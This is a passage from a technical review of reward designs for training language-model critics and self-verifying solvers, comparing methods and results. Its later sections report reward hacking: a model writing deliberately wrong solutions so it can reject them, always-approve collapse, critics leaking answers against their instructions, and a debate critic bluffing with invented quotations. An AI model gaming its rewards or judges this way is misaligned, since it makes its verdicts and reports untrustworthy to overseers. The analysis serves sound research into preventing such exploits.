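Accepting doubtful solutions is reasonable if the only goal is a correct final answer and the solver ruins half of the correct solutions it revises. It is still a flaw in the critic's verdicts, and it gives the critic little practice at explaining errors.

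The usual form of GRPO would cancel the smaller reward of 0.2 for keeping a correct solution, just as it cancels class weights, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Critique-RL instead uses RLOO, a related method that also compares outputs for the same prompt but does not do this division.

### Training the verdict before the advice

Xi and colleagues responded by splitting the training into two stages. The first uses a verdict-only reward of 1 or 0, written r_dis. The critic maximizes

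r_dis − β · KL(imitation model, critic)

where KL is a measure of how far the critic's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. The second stage adds the correct-revision reward, r_refine, and measures the drift from the critic that finished the first stage:

r_refine + β₁ · r_dis − β₂ · KL(first-stage critic, critic)

The verdict term and the KL term keep the critic from sacrificing accurate verdicts to get better revisions. The paper gives the weight on the verdict term, β₁, as 0.2 in its main setup but 0.9 in its tests of different settings, so the weight is uncertain.

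The table gives results with 7-billion-parameter models. Each cell shows the solver's accuracy after revision, then the accuracy of the critic's verdicts, both in percent. The CTRL row shows results for a critic that Xi and colleagues trained with CTRL's method for comparison.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 / – | 75.66 / – | 63.39 / – |
| Imitation only | 51.84 / 67.59 | 78.77 / 79.42 | 59.45 / 68.67 |
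| CTRL's method | 53.86 / 71.42 | 81.35 / 83.44 | 64.96 / 71.66 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 / 85.20 | 87.72 / 90.43 | 65.75 / 78.09 |

Critique-RL's largest advantage over CTRL's method is almost 14 points, in verdicts on MATH. Its advantage in revised answers is 4.5 points on MATH, 6.4 on GSM8K and only 0.8 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

With the 3-billion-parameter models, the full method reached 48.6% accuracy on MATH after revision. Skipping the verdict stage lowered this to 47.6%, and stopping after that stage lowered it to 45.9%. Removing the verdict and KL terms from the second stage lowered accuracy after revision to 47.3% and verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%. On AQuA, the same removal lowered verdict accuracy from 69.9% to 61.6%.

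Replacing the correct-revision reward with the correction reward in the second stage lowered the MATH score by only 0.9 points, and verdicts stayed 82.0% accurate. The verdict training therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm that the correction reward caused on its own.

Xi and colleagues also had GPT-4o review 600 critiques that had led the solver from a wrong answer to a right one, and it rated 93.3% of them high quality. This is encouraging, but the sample left out every critique that failed to help, so the result doesn't show how often the critic invents errors.

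### Other combinations of verdicts and revisions

SCOP, the method of Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, trains one model to solve problems, criticize its solutions and correct them. A critique earns

m/n + h

where m of the n corrections are right and h is −1 if simple rules detect a "hallucination" in the critique. The rules detect one in two cases: when the critique reports a flaw in a solution with the right answer, and when it finds no flaw in a solution with a wrong answer.

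These rules compare the verdict with the outcome label and do not check the critique's claims. If the critic rejects the example solution for dividing by 2, the rules detect no problem with the critique, and only the low share of right corrections counts against it.

In the final runs, h was +1 instead of 0 when the rules detected nothing. This doubled the difference in reward between right and wrong verdicts and raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76.13% to 78.45%. But using 0 and +1 also raised accuracy, to 77.51%, even though this only adds 1 to every critique's reward compared with using −1 and 0. Part of the gain may therefore not come from a stronger penalty.

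Removing the critique reward lowered accuracy from 78.41% to 73.23%. This test removed both parts of the reward, the share of corrections that were right and the verdict rules, so it shows only that the two together helped.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) began with a critic whose verdicts had improved much more than its advice. Imitation training raised the verdict accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on competition problems from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critiques often gave vague suggestions or repeated the question.

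Tang and colleagues use the reward R_j + λR_r, where R_j is again a verdict-only reward of 1 or 0. R_r is the share of eight revisions that are correct, and the critic receives it only when it rejects a wrong solution. The critic therefore gets no extra reward for accepting a correct solution that the solver then keeps. To save computation, they set λ to 0 for the first 600 training steps and to 1 for the next 300.

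They also continued training the same critic after the first 600 steps, with either λ = 0 or λ = 1. This comparison best isolates the effect of the refinement reward. The table gives the solver's accuracy after revision.

| Test set | More verdict-only training | Refinement reward added |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 21.7% | 23.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.6% | 55.7% |

The refinement reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points. With a stronger critic and solver, both built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the reward raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered it on the other two sets. That experiment had no control group with extra verdict-only training.

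The critics also located errors well, although they were trained without step labels. They averaged 68.0 and 77.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 49.7 and 68.8 for the models they started from. Their outputs grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for the Qwen critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the DeepSeek critic. Tang and colleagues don't report ProcessBench scores for critics trained on verdicts alone, so the refinement reward may not have caused these improvements.

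Yang, Wang and colleagues gave critiques a reward of 0.7 for a right verdict and added a refinement term. If k of n revisions are right, the critique earns an extra 0.1k/n for accepting the solution or 0.7k/n for rejecting it. They tested this with n = 1 to limit computation. Their plots show improvements in both solving and judging.

This extra term depends on the critic's verdict, not on whether the verdict is right. A critic that rejects a correct solution can still earn 0.7 if the solver keeps its answer, only 0.1 less than the 0.8 for accepting the solution.

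The next table extends the earlier calculation to these rewards, again assuming that, after a rejection, the solver corrects 30% of wrong solutions and makes 50% of right ones wrong.

| Reward | Rejecting pays if the chance that the solution is right is below |
|---|---|
| Correct revision only | 37.5% |
| Critique-RL's second stage, with β₁ = 0.2 | 42% |
| SCOP, with h = −1 or +1 | 48% |
| Verdict only | 50% |
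| RefCritic, with λ = 1 | 57% |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | 67% |
| Correction reward | 75% |

The thresholds depend on the solver, so a team could measure its solver's repair and spoiling rates before choosing weights. Balancing the training data, as both Tang and colleagues and Yang, Wang and colleagues do, would not remove a bias that comes from the reward itself.

### Critics that give away the answer

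The refinement reward creates a new shortcut. A critic can solve the problem and tell the solver the answer. In the example, it could write "The answer should be x = 7", and all eight revisions would probably be right. That would earn a higher reward than the good critique, which led to seven correct revisions.

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) warn that this can be the best strategy on self-contained tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The critic then acts as a second solver, which limits how well it works with other solvers and tasks. Their critics advise AI agents that search for information or act in simulated households, where the agent still has to carry out the remaining actions.

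With a verdict-only reward, a critic can re-solve the problem without losing reward. With the refinement reward, it gets more reward for passing on the answer it finds, and it can also avoid a penalty for inventing errors. Suppose a critique wrongly objects to dividing by 2 in step 3, then adds that the answer should be 7, which is correct. The solver can ignore the objection and copy the answer, and the critique still receives the full reward.

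It is hard to decide how much help is too much. The good critique corrects step 2 to 2x = 14, which is one division away from the answer. In a longer problem, correcting one line would leave the solver much more to do.

CTRL's prompt includes the instruction "Do NOT provide direct solutions". Tang and colleagues instructed RefCritic not to solve the problem or reveal any answer, and used rules to remove examples that risked giving away solutions from its imitation data. But neither method's reward penalizes leaking an answer, so reinforcement learning can still favor critiques that break these instructions.

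In one of SCOP's published examples, the critic finds an algebra mistake, writes out the corrected expression and then leaks the correct final answer, 10. It also calls earlier steps correct "in both solutions", although it is criticizing only one. The critic learned to imitate critiques from a model that could see a reference solution, which may explain the wording.

Some evidence suggests that critics do more than supply answers. CTRL's critic started from a model that solved 7.88% of the competition programming problems, yet it raised GPT-4o's success rate on them from 20.61% to 23.03%. If GPT-4o had simply copied the weaker model's programs, its success rate would probably have fallen. But GPT-4o could have copied selectively, and the critic may have become better at solving problems during training. On another programming test, GPT-4o did worse with CTRL's critic (33.39%) than with the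 untrained one (35.36%).

Xie and colleagues also found that programs changed more after CTRL's critiques than after the solver's self-critiques. The average similarity between the original and revised programs was 0.313 with CTRL and 0.482 with self-critique. The researchers suggest that CTRL recommends larger structural changes. A critic that supplied a complete solution would produce the same pattern, so low similarity doesn't rule out leakage.

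Neither Critique-RL nor RefCritic reports how often its trained critics reveal the answer. A first way to measure this would be to search critiques of wrong solutions for the known answer. This would miss hints that give the answer indirectly, such as 2x = 14, and wrongly flag common numbers that appear for other reasons.

A better test would remove the final answer and any newly derived lines from each critique, then have the solver revise again. If accuracy fell to the level the solver reaches when told only "incorrect", the critic's explanations had contributed little. Researchers could run this test on a few hundred critiques without adding it to training.

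### Solvers that would have succeeded anyway

A correct revision doesn't show that the critique helped, because the solver can succeed on a second attempt without any advice. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o review 600 successful cases, and 3.8% of the critiques had the wrong verdict, so in those cases the solver reached the right answer even though the critique failed to reject its faulty solution.

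Another of their experiments suggests that this can happen much more often. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, solved 21.63% of problems from TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. Its accuracy rose to 29.75% after it revised its work using critiques from an imitation-trained critic. But only 24.38% of that critic's verdicts were right, close to the 21.63% it would have scored by accepting everything. Much of the gain may have come from giving the solver a second attempt.

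The full Critique-RL method raised verdict accuracy on the same test to 51.13%, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only to 30.38%. This is 8.75 points higher than on the solver's first attempt and 0.63 points higher than after revision with the imitation-trained critic.

Polezhaev and colleagues tested a no-critique baseline during training to measure what a critique adds. The solver continues several times from the same point without a critique, and the critique's advantage is its success rate minus this baseline. In the equation example, suppose three of eight revisions are right without a critique. The baseline is then 0.375, so the good critique gets +0.5, the bare word "incorrect" gets 0 and the invented error gets −0.25.

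The no-critique baseline helps most when all the critiques in a group are bad. If half of them report a nonexistent error and get a reward of 0.125, while the others accept the solution and get 0, GRPO reinforces the false error reports. The no-critique baseline gives both kinds of critique a negative advantage. Late in training, when most critiques help, it has the drawback of reinforcing even mediocre critiques if they do better than no advice.

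In the experiment, the no-critique baseline improved results early but later fell behind the ordinary group comparison. The test used only 20 tasks and gave no measure of uncertainty, so it doesn't establish which method is better. Polezhaev and colleagues also show that subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of training unchanged in a simple policy-gradient method. The subtraction can reduce noise but doesn't change which critiques earn the most reward.

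The no-critique baseline is more clearly useful for evaluation, because it lets readers see when a critic does harm. On questions that required combining several passages, Qwen3-4B succeeded 21.56% of the time alone, 23.25% with an untrained critic and 46.88% with a trained one. Kimi K3, a stronger model, fell from 38.56% alone to 30.19% with critiques from an untrained copy of itself, but rose to 51.00% with the small trained critic.

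For mathematics, the equivalent control would be a solver that revises its work without a critique, rather than one that makes a single attempt. Another control would be to give the solver a critique written for a different solution, so that it still receives text of similar length and style.

Solvers that ignore critiques cause a different problem, because they can't give the critic a useful training signal. Suppose a solver succeeds half the time whatever it reads, and each critique gets one revision. Some critiques will score 1 and others 0 by luck, and GRPO will reinforce the lucky ones. Averaging over more revisions brings the critiques' scores closer together, but GRPO then divides by their standard deviation, which enlarges the remaining chance differences again.

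The value of a critique also depends on which solver uses it. Polezhaev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the passage questions until it stopped improving, at 49.69%. A critic trained with the original solver then added 2.00 points, while a critic trained with the improved solver added 13.88. But on questions that required searching Wikipedia, the first critic added slightly more. A refinement reward therefore measures usefulness to a particular solver, and advice that helps a small model may be useless or distracting to a stronger one.

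### Whether the extra sampling is worth it

The refinement reward takes a lot of compute because the solver must write new solutions to evaluate each critique. Tang and colleagues sampled eight critiques for each of the 128 solutions in a batch. If every critique had required eight revisions, each batch would have needed 8,192 revisions. The actual number was smaller because only correct rejections could earn the refinement reward, but the verdict-only stage needed no revisions. The refinement stage therefore used more compute to gain 1.3 to 2.1 points over the same number of verdict-only steps.

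A full SCOP training run took about 960 GPU hours, or five days on eight A100 processors. Bao and colleagues compared sampling more critiques with sampling more corrections. With four critiques per solution and four corrections per critique, their Qwen model averaged 78.01%. Raising the corrections per critique to 16 increased this only to 78.28%, while raising the critiques per solution to 16 instead increased it to 81.07%. Both options require 64 corrections per solution, but the second requires 16 critiques rather than four.

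Polezhaev and colleagues similarly found that using one continuation per critique gave about the same final results as using five, though with more fluctuation during training. These experiments suggest that comparing more critiques is more useful than measuring each one precisely. A single revision is still a noisy test. In the equation example, the good critique leads to a wrong revision one time in eight, and the critique with the invented error leads to a correct revision just as often.

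Using a critic also takes more computation than solving the problem once, because the system has to generate a solution, a critique and a revision. Xi and colleagues compared this with giving a solver more attempts. Their 7-billion-parameter solver scored 58.40% on MATH after one critique and revision. A solver trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 49.78% with one attempt, 52.39% with a majority vote among three and 56.75% with a vote among twelve. Using the critic was more efficient in this test, although the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the critic.

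The case for the refinement reward is weaker when a program can't grade the revisions. If a critique of a proof led to eight revisions, experts or a trained model would have to judge all eight, while a meta-verifier, which checks the critique directly, would make only one judgment.

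## Training a model that judges its own solutions

A model that judges its own solutions can earn more reward by making them easier to judge. Under the reward of Yang, Wang and colleagues, a critic earns 0.7[pP1 + (1 − p)P2] on average, where p is the share of solutions that are right, and P1 and P2 are the shares of right and wrong solutions that it judges correctly. A critic that judges another solver's work can change only P1 and P2, but a model that judges its own work can also change p. If all of its solutions are wrong and it rejects them all, it averages 0.7. If it tries to solve the problems and judges 75% of its solutions correctly, it averages 0.525.

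### Writing wrong solutions on purpose

Yang, Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model either on critiques alone or on solutions and critiques together. In each case they compared fixed solutions sampled before training with fresh ones from the current model.

| Training reward | Fixed solutions | Fresh solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques only | Better results | The model wrote wrong solutions and rejected them all |
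| Solutions and critiques | Worse results | Better results |

Wrong solutions are easy to write. For 3(x − 2) = x + 8, any answer except 7 is wrong, and so is a solution that stops without an answer. If every solution is wrong, the critic can judge them all correctly by always writing "wrong", without reading them.

It is less clear how the model came to do this. In the critique-only runs, the solutions played no part in the updates, so training never directly reinforced a wrong solution. But the two roles share the same weights, so strengthening the verdict "wrong" may have made the model worse at solving. More wrong solutions would then have increased the reward for rejecting them. In that case, the model would have drifted into producing wrong solutions without planning to, and nothing in training would have corrected it. The paper says the model "seems to identify a shortcut" and calls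 the wrong solutions deliberate, but it gives no examples or counts of them.

Training on fixed solutions removes the exploit because the critic never judges anything the model writes during training. Half of the fixed solutions were correct, so a critic that rejected everything would have averaged only 0.35.

Another way to remove the incentive is to reward the model for solving the problem correctly. A wrong solution then earns 0, the lowest reward in its group, so it can never get a positive advantage, however easy it is to judge.

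With that protection in place, fresh solutions are useful because they let the critic practice on the mistakes the solver currently makes. The solver improved so much during training that solutions from the starting model would no longer have represented its work well. Joint training on fresh solutions raised average solving accuracy 2.6 points above training on solving alone. Critique accuracy was 4.8 points higher than with critique-only training on fixed solutions, but those two setups differed in both the reward and the source of the solutions. Joint training converged more slowly and took more computation.

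In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for fresh solutions in programming. They trained one model to write programs and to compare pairs of them. It did better on all three test sets when the pairs came from the current model than when they came from the starting model.

### Whether filtering is enough

In joint training, Yang, Wang and colleagues use their filter, which keeps one right and one wrong solution from each group of five. With the filter on, a model that got every solution wrong would have nothing to judge, so the exploit could not have continued in the form they describe. They don't say whether the filter was on in the critique-only run with fresh solutions, so the exploit doesn't prove that the filter fails.

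The filter stops the model from gaining by always giving the same verdict, but the model can still gain by writing wrong solutions that are easy to recognize. If it solves a problem properly 20% of the time and writes obvious nonsense the other 80%, about 67% of groups of five will contain both kinds. The filter keeps one correct and one wrong solution from each of these groups, and the critic can tell them apart perfectly and earn 0.7 every time. Even if only 2% of solutions are right, about 10% of groups will pass. Dropping the other groups does not lower the model's average reward, because the average counts only the critiques that remain.

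Singh and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the "Empty Solution Loop". If the critic trains on pairs of wrong programs, the solver may start to write empty or trivially wrong ones, which the critic can easily reject. They warn of this even though their solver also gets a reward for correct programs. To prevent it, they train the critic only on pairs with at least one correct program. They don't measure how much worse the solver gets without this rule, and the rule still allows pairs of one correct and one empty program, which would be easy to judge.

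However, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* trains models only to judge their own newly generated solutions and reports no collapse. Its filters discard malformed or very long solutions, solutions without a single final answer, and problems on which every attempt was wrong. Each batch then contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

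| Model | Trained only to solve | Trained only to judge its own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 38.4% |

These models had not learned to write wrong solutions. The filters are a likely reason, especially the one that removes malformed solutions, since malformed output is the crudest way to be wrong. But this is untested, because the study included no training run without the filters. The study also started from models already tuned to follow instructions, whereas Yang, Wang and colleagues started from a base model that had been fine-tuned only briefly to imitate example critiques.

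### Calling flawed proofs correct

Shao and colleagues saw the opposite bias in DeepSeekMath-V2. When they asked their solver to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate critic easily found flaws. The solver could repair flaws that the critic pointed out. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same overconfidence in models trained on final answers.

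Training makes this bias worse if the model's approval of its own work becomes its reward. *Soft-SVeRL* describes an always-yes collapse in which a model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while its measured reward rose. The direction of the bias thus depends on what the training rewards. If the model is rewarded for accurate verdicts, wrong solutions are the easiest to judge accurately, but if it is rewarded for approval, the easiest strategy is to approve everything.

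Shao and colleagues avoided both by having the separate critic score the proof and the meta-verifier's standards apply to the self-assessment. The reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 · R_proof + 0.24 · R_self)

R_self = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Here s is the critic's score for the proof, which is also R_proof, and s′ is the solver's score for its own proof. R_meta is the quality rating of the written self-assessment. The values in the table are for correctly formatted responses with R_meta = 1.

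| Proof and self-assessment | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof, assessed as correct | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed proof, flaws admitted | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed proof, claimed correct | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 × 1 | 0 |
| Proof with a minor error, error admitted | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 | 0.62 |
| Proof with a minor error, claimed correct | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.50 |

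Admitting a flaw always earns a higher reward than denying it, provided the solver correctly identifies the flaw. If the solver says its proof has a minor error but describes one that isn't there, R_meta is 0 and the reward is 0.38, less than the 0.50 for claiming that the proof is correct.

The large weight on the proof's score discourages the solver from writing bad proofs on purpose. A solver that wrote a worthless proof and described its faults perfectly would earn a reward of 0.24. If the reward depended only on the self-assessment, the same output would earn 1, as much as a correct proof.

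The weights do not affect how confident the solver should be before it claims success. Suppose a proof is either correct, with probability c, or fatally flawed. Claiming that it is correct adds 0.24c to the expected reward, and admitting a flaw adds 0.24(1 − c)m, where m is the expected quality of the admission if the proof is flawed. If the solver can always name the real fault (m = 1), it should claim success only when c is above 50%. If m is 0.5, the threshold falls to 33%, so a solver that is bad at locating errors still has a reason to be overconfident.

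Pan, Bao and colleagues use a similar reward for problems with known answers, and their model also writes the solution and verdict in one output. A right solution earns 1 if the model accepts it and 0.5 if it doesn't, while a wrong solution earns 0.25 if the model rejects it and 0 otherwise. This also limits what the model can earn by writing a deliberately wrong solution. But the reward favors some overconfidence. If a solution has probability c of being right, accepting it earns c on average and rejecting it earns 0.5c + 0.25(1 − c), so the model should accept any solution with more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

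When every proof in a group is fatally flawed, DeepSeekMath-V2's formula rewards only self-assessment. If four of eight outputs admit their flaws and earn 0.24, and the other four earn 0, the usual form of GRPO gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The solver can then learn to assess its proofs honestly from problems it can't solve. It might also learn to prefer proofs with obvious faults, because obvious faults are easier to describe correctly than subtle ones. The partial credit for nearly correct proofs discourages this.

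To test the trained solver, Shao and colleagues had it write and revise proofs for 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 32 independent runs per problem. The proofs to which the solver gave its highest scores were significantly better than average, so its scores reflect proof quality to some degree. But the team's own critic graded the proofs, and the paper doesn't report how often the solver still called a flawed proof correct.

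### Rewarding only the last verdict

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write a short critique and a verdict after each step of its own solution. Only the verdict on the final answer earns a reward for judging. Xu and colleagues expect this reward to improve the step critiques too, much as rewarding the final answer improves the steps of a solution.

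The reward for the last verdict changes only the probabilities of the critique tokens, so it never directly reinforces a wrong solution. Later in training, the model alternates every 40 updates between a reward for solving and a reward for the last verdict. A correct solution receives no reward during the verdict phases, which briefly recreates the conditions for the exploit in which the model deliberately writes wrong solutions. Even so, solving accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.4% instead of collapsing, perhaps because the solving phases corrected any damage.

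The next table compares three versions of the model. GPT-5-mini supplied the step labels, because nobody had labeled the steps by hand.

| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Sound steps accepted | Faulty steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.8% | 11.4% | 94.3% | 31.1% |
| Imitation, then rewards for solving | 95.7% | 21.2% | 93.9% | 31.6% |
| Imitation, then rewards for solving and the last verdict | 89.8% | 42.6% | 85.1% | 57.3% |

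After imitation training, the model accepted nearly everything it wrote, and rewarding it for solving problems hardly changed its verdicts on individual steps. Rewarding its last verdict nearly doubled the share of faulty steps it flagged. This is fairly direct evidence that a reward for one verdict can improve the checks that come before it, although the result comes from one small model and a single training run.

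The improvement came with many false alarms. The paper's counts imply that only 49% of the steps the final model flagged were wrong, down from 57% without the verdict reward. The true share may be even lower. On AIME 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 10.1% of the steps as wrong, while GPT-5-mini labeled 19.2% as wrong. By Claude's labels, the final model accepted 80.1% of correct steps and flagged 64.4% of wrong ones, so only about 27% of the steps it flagged on those problems were wrong.

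Xu and colleagues argue that the model didn't exploit its reward, because it flagged 23% of steps, close to the roughly 19% that were faulty. This shows that the model didn't give every step the same verdict, but flagging steps at random could produce the same rate. The model still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. In one solution, it approved the statement that 3 megaparsecs is 3,000 parsecs, when the right figure is 3 million.

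### Being right and being convincing

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also uses one model as solver and critic, but gives the two roles opposing rewards. A weaker, frozen model reads the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − r. The total is always 1, so the model can't raise it by writing bad solutions for itself to reject.

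The critic gains from any objection that sways the vote, whether or not it is true. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, and it often complained about ambiguous wording in the problem. When the researchers made the voting model even weaker, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. Without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and won almost every vote.

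In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and used true labels to train two critics on its solutions, to find out what a critic could learn. One critic was rewarded when its own verdict was correct, and it learned to judge the solutions reasonably well. The other was rewarded when the voting model reached the right verdict after reading its critique, and it improved only slowly.

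The two rewards measure different things, so their levels aren't comparable, but the difference in progress suggests that giving the right verdict is much easier than getting another model to accept it. The paper suggests that the voting model's decisions may be too noisy to learn from, or that the model may be too resistant to changing them. The critic also has to show that the final answer is wrong, which takes more than finding an error. Even if step 2 of the equation is wrong, a later mistake could have canceled the error.

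A reward for persuasion depends on the text of the critique, not only on its verdict. But a false argument for the right verdict gets the same reward as a true one if the voting model accepts it. The researchers didn't examine the critiques from this experiment, so it is unknown whether the slow improvement came from better explanations.

### Choosing the solutions, the models and the measurements

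Fixed solutions are safer when only critiques earn a reward. Yang, Wang and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both found that fresh solutions are better when correct solutions also earn one. A team that wants to use fresh solutions with a verdict-only reward should at least copy the filters in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* and check that solving accuracy does not fall.

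The case for separate models is less settled, because none of these studies compared shared and separate weights with everything else equal. A separate critic can't become more lenient as the solver trains, but it takes more memory and can fall behind the solver. The debate researchers found that critics they didn't train alongside the solver were no better than no critic. Shao and colleagues compromised by using a separate critic to score the solver during each round of training, but their single final model both writes and checks proofs.

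When one model learns both to solve and to judge, the training schedule also affects its solving accuracy. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3% when training alternated between phases of solving and judging. It averaged 38.9% when trained only to solve, and 37.2% when every update mixed both tasks.

Under any design, the critic's reward is a poor measure of progress because it is highest when the solutions are worthless. The most useful check is the model's accuracy in solving problems kept out of training. Researchers should also record the share of correct solutions before any filtering, and measure P1 and P2 on both the model's own solutions and a fixed set from another solver.

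| Pattern during training | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Verdict reward rises while solving accuracy falls | The model is writing solutions that are easy to reject |
| P2 rises on the model's own solutions but not on another solver's | The critic recognizes its own bad solutions but hasn't improved at checking |
| P1 is near 1 and P2 is low on the model's own solutions | The model approves whatever it writes |
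| The share of flagged steps looks right, but most flags are false | The critic has learned how often to report errors, not where they are |

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that, after training only on its own solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 62.3% accuracy, up from 45.6%. This improvement would be unlikely if the model had only learned to spot its own deliberate mistakes.
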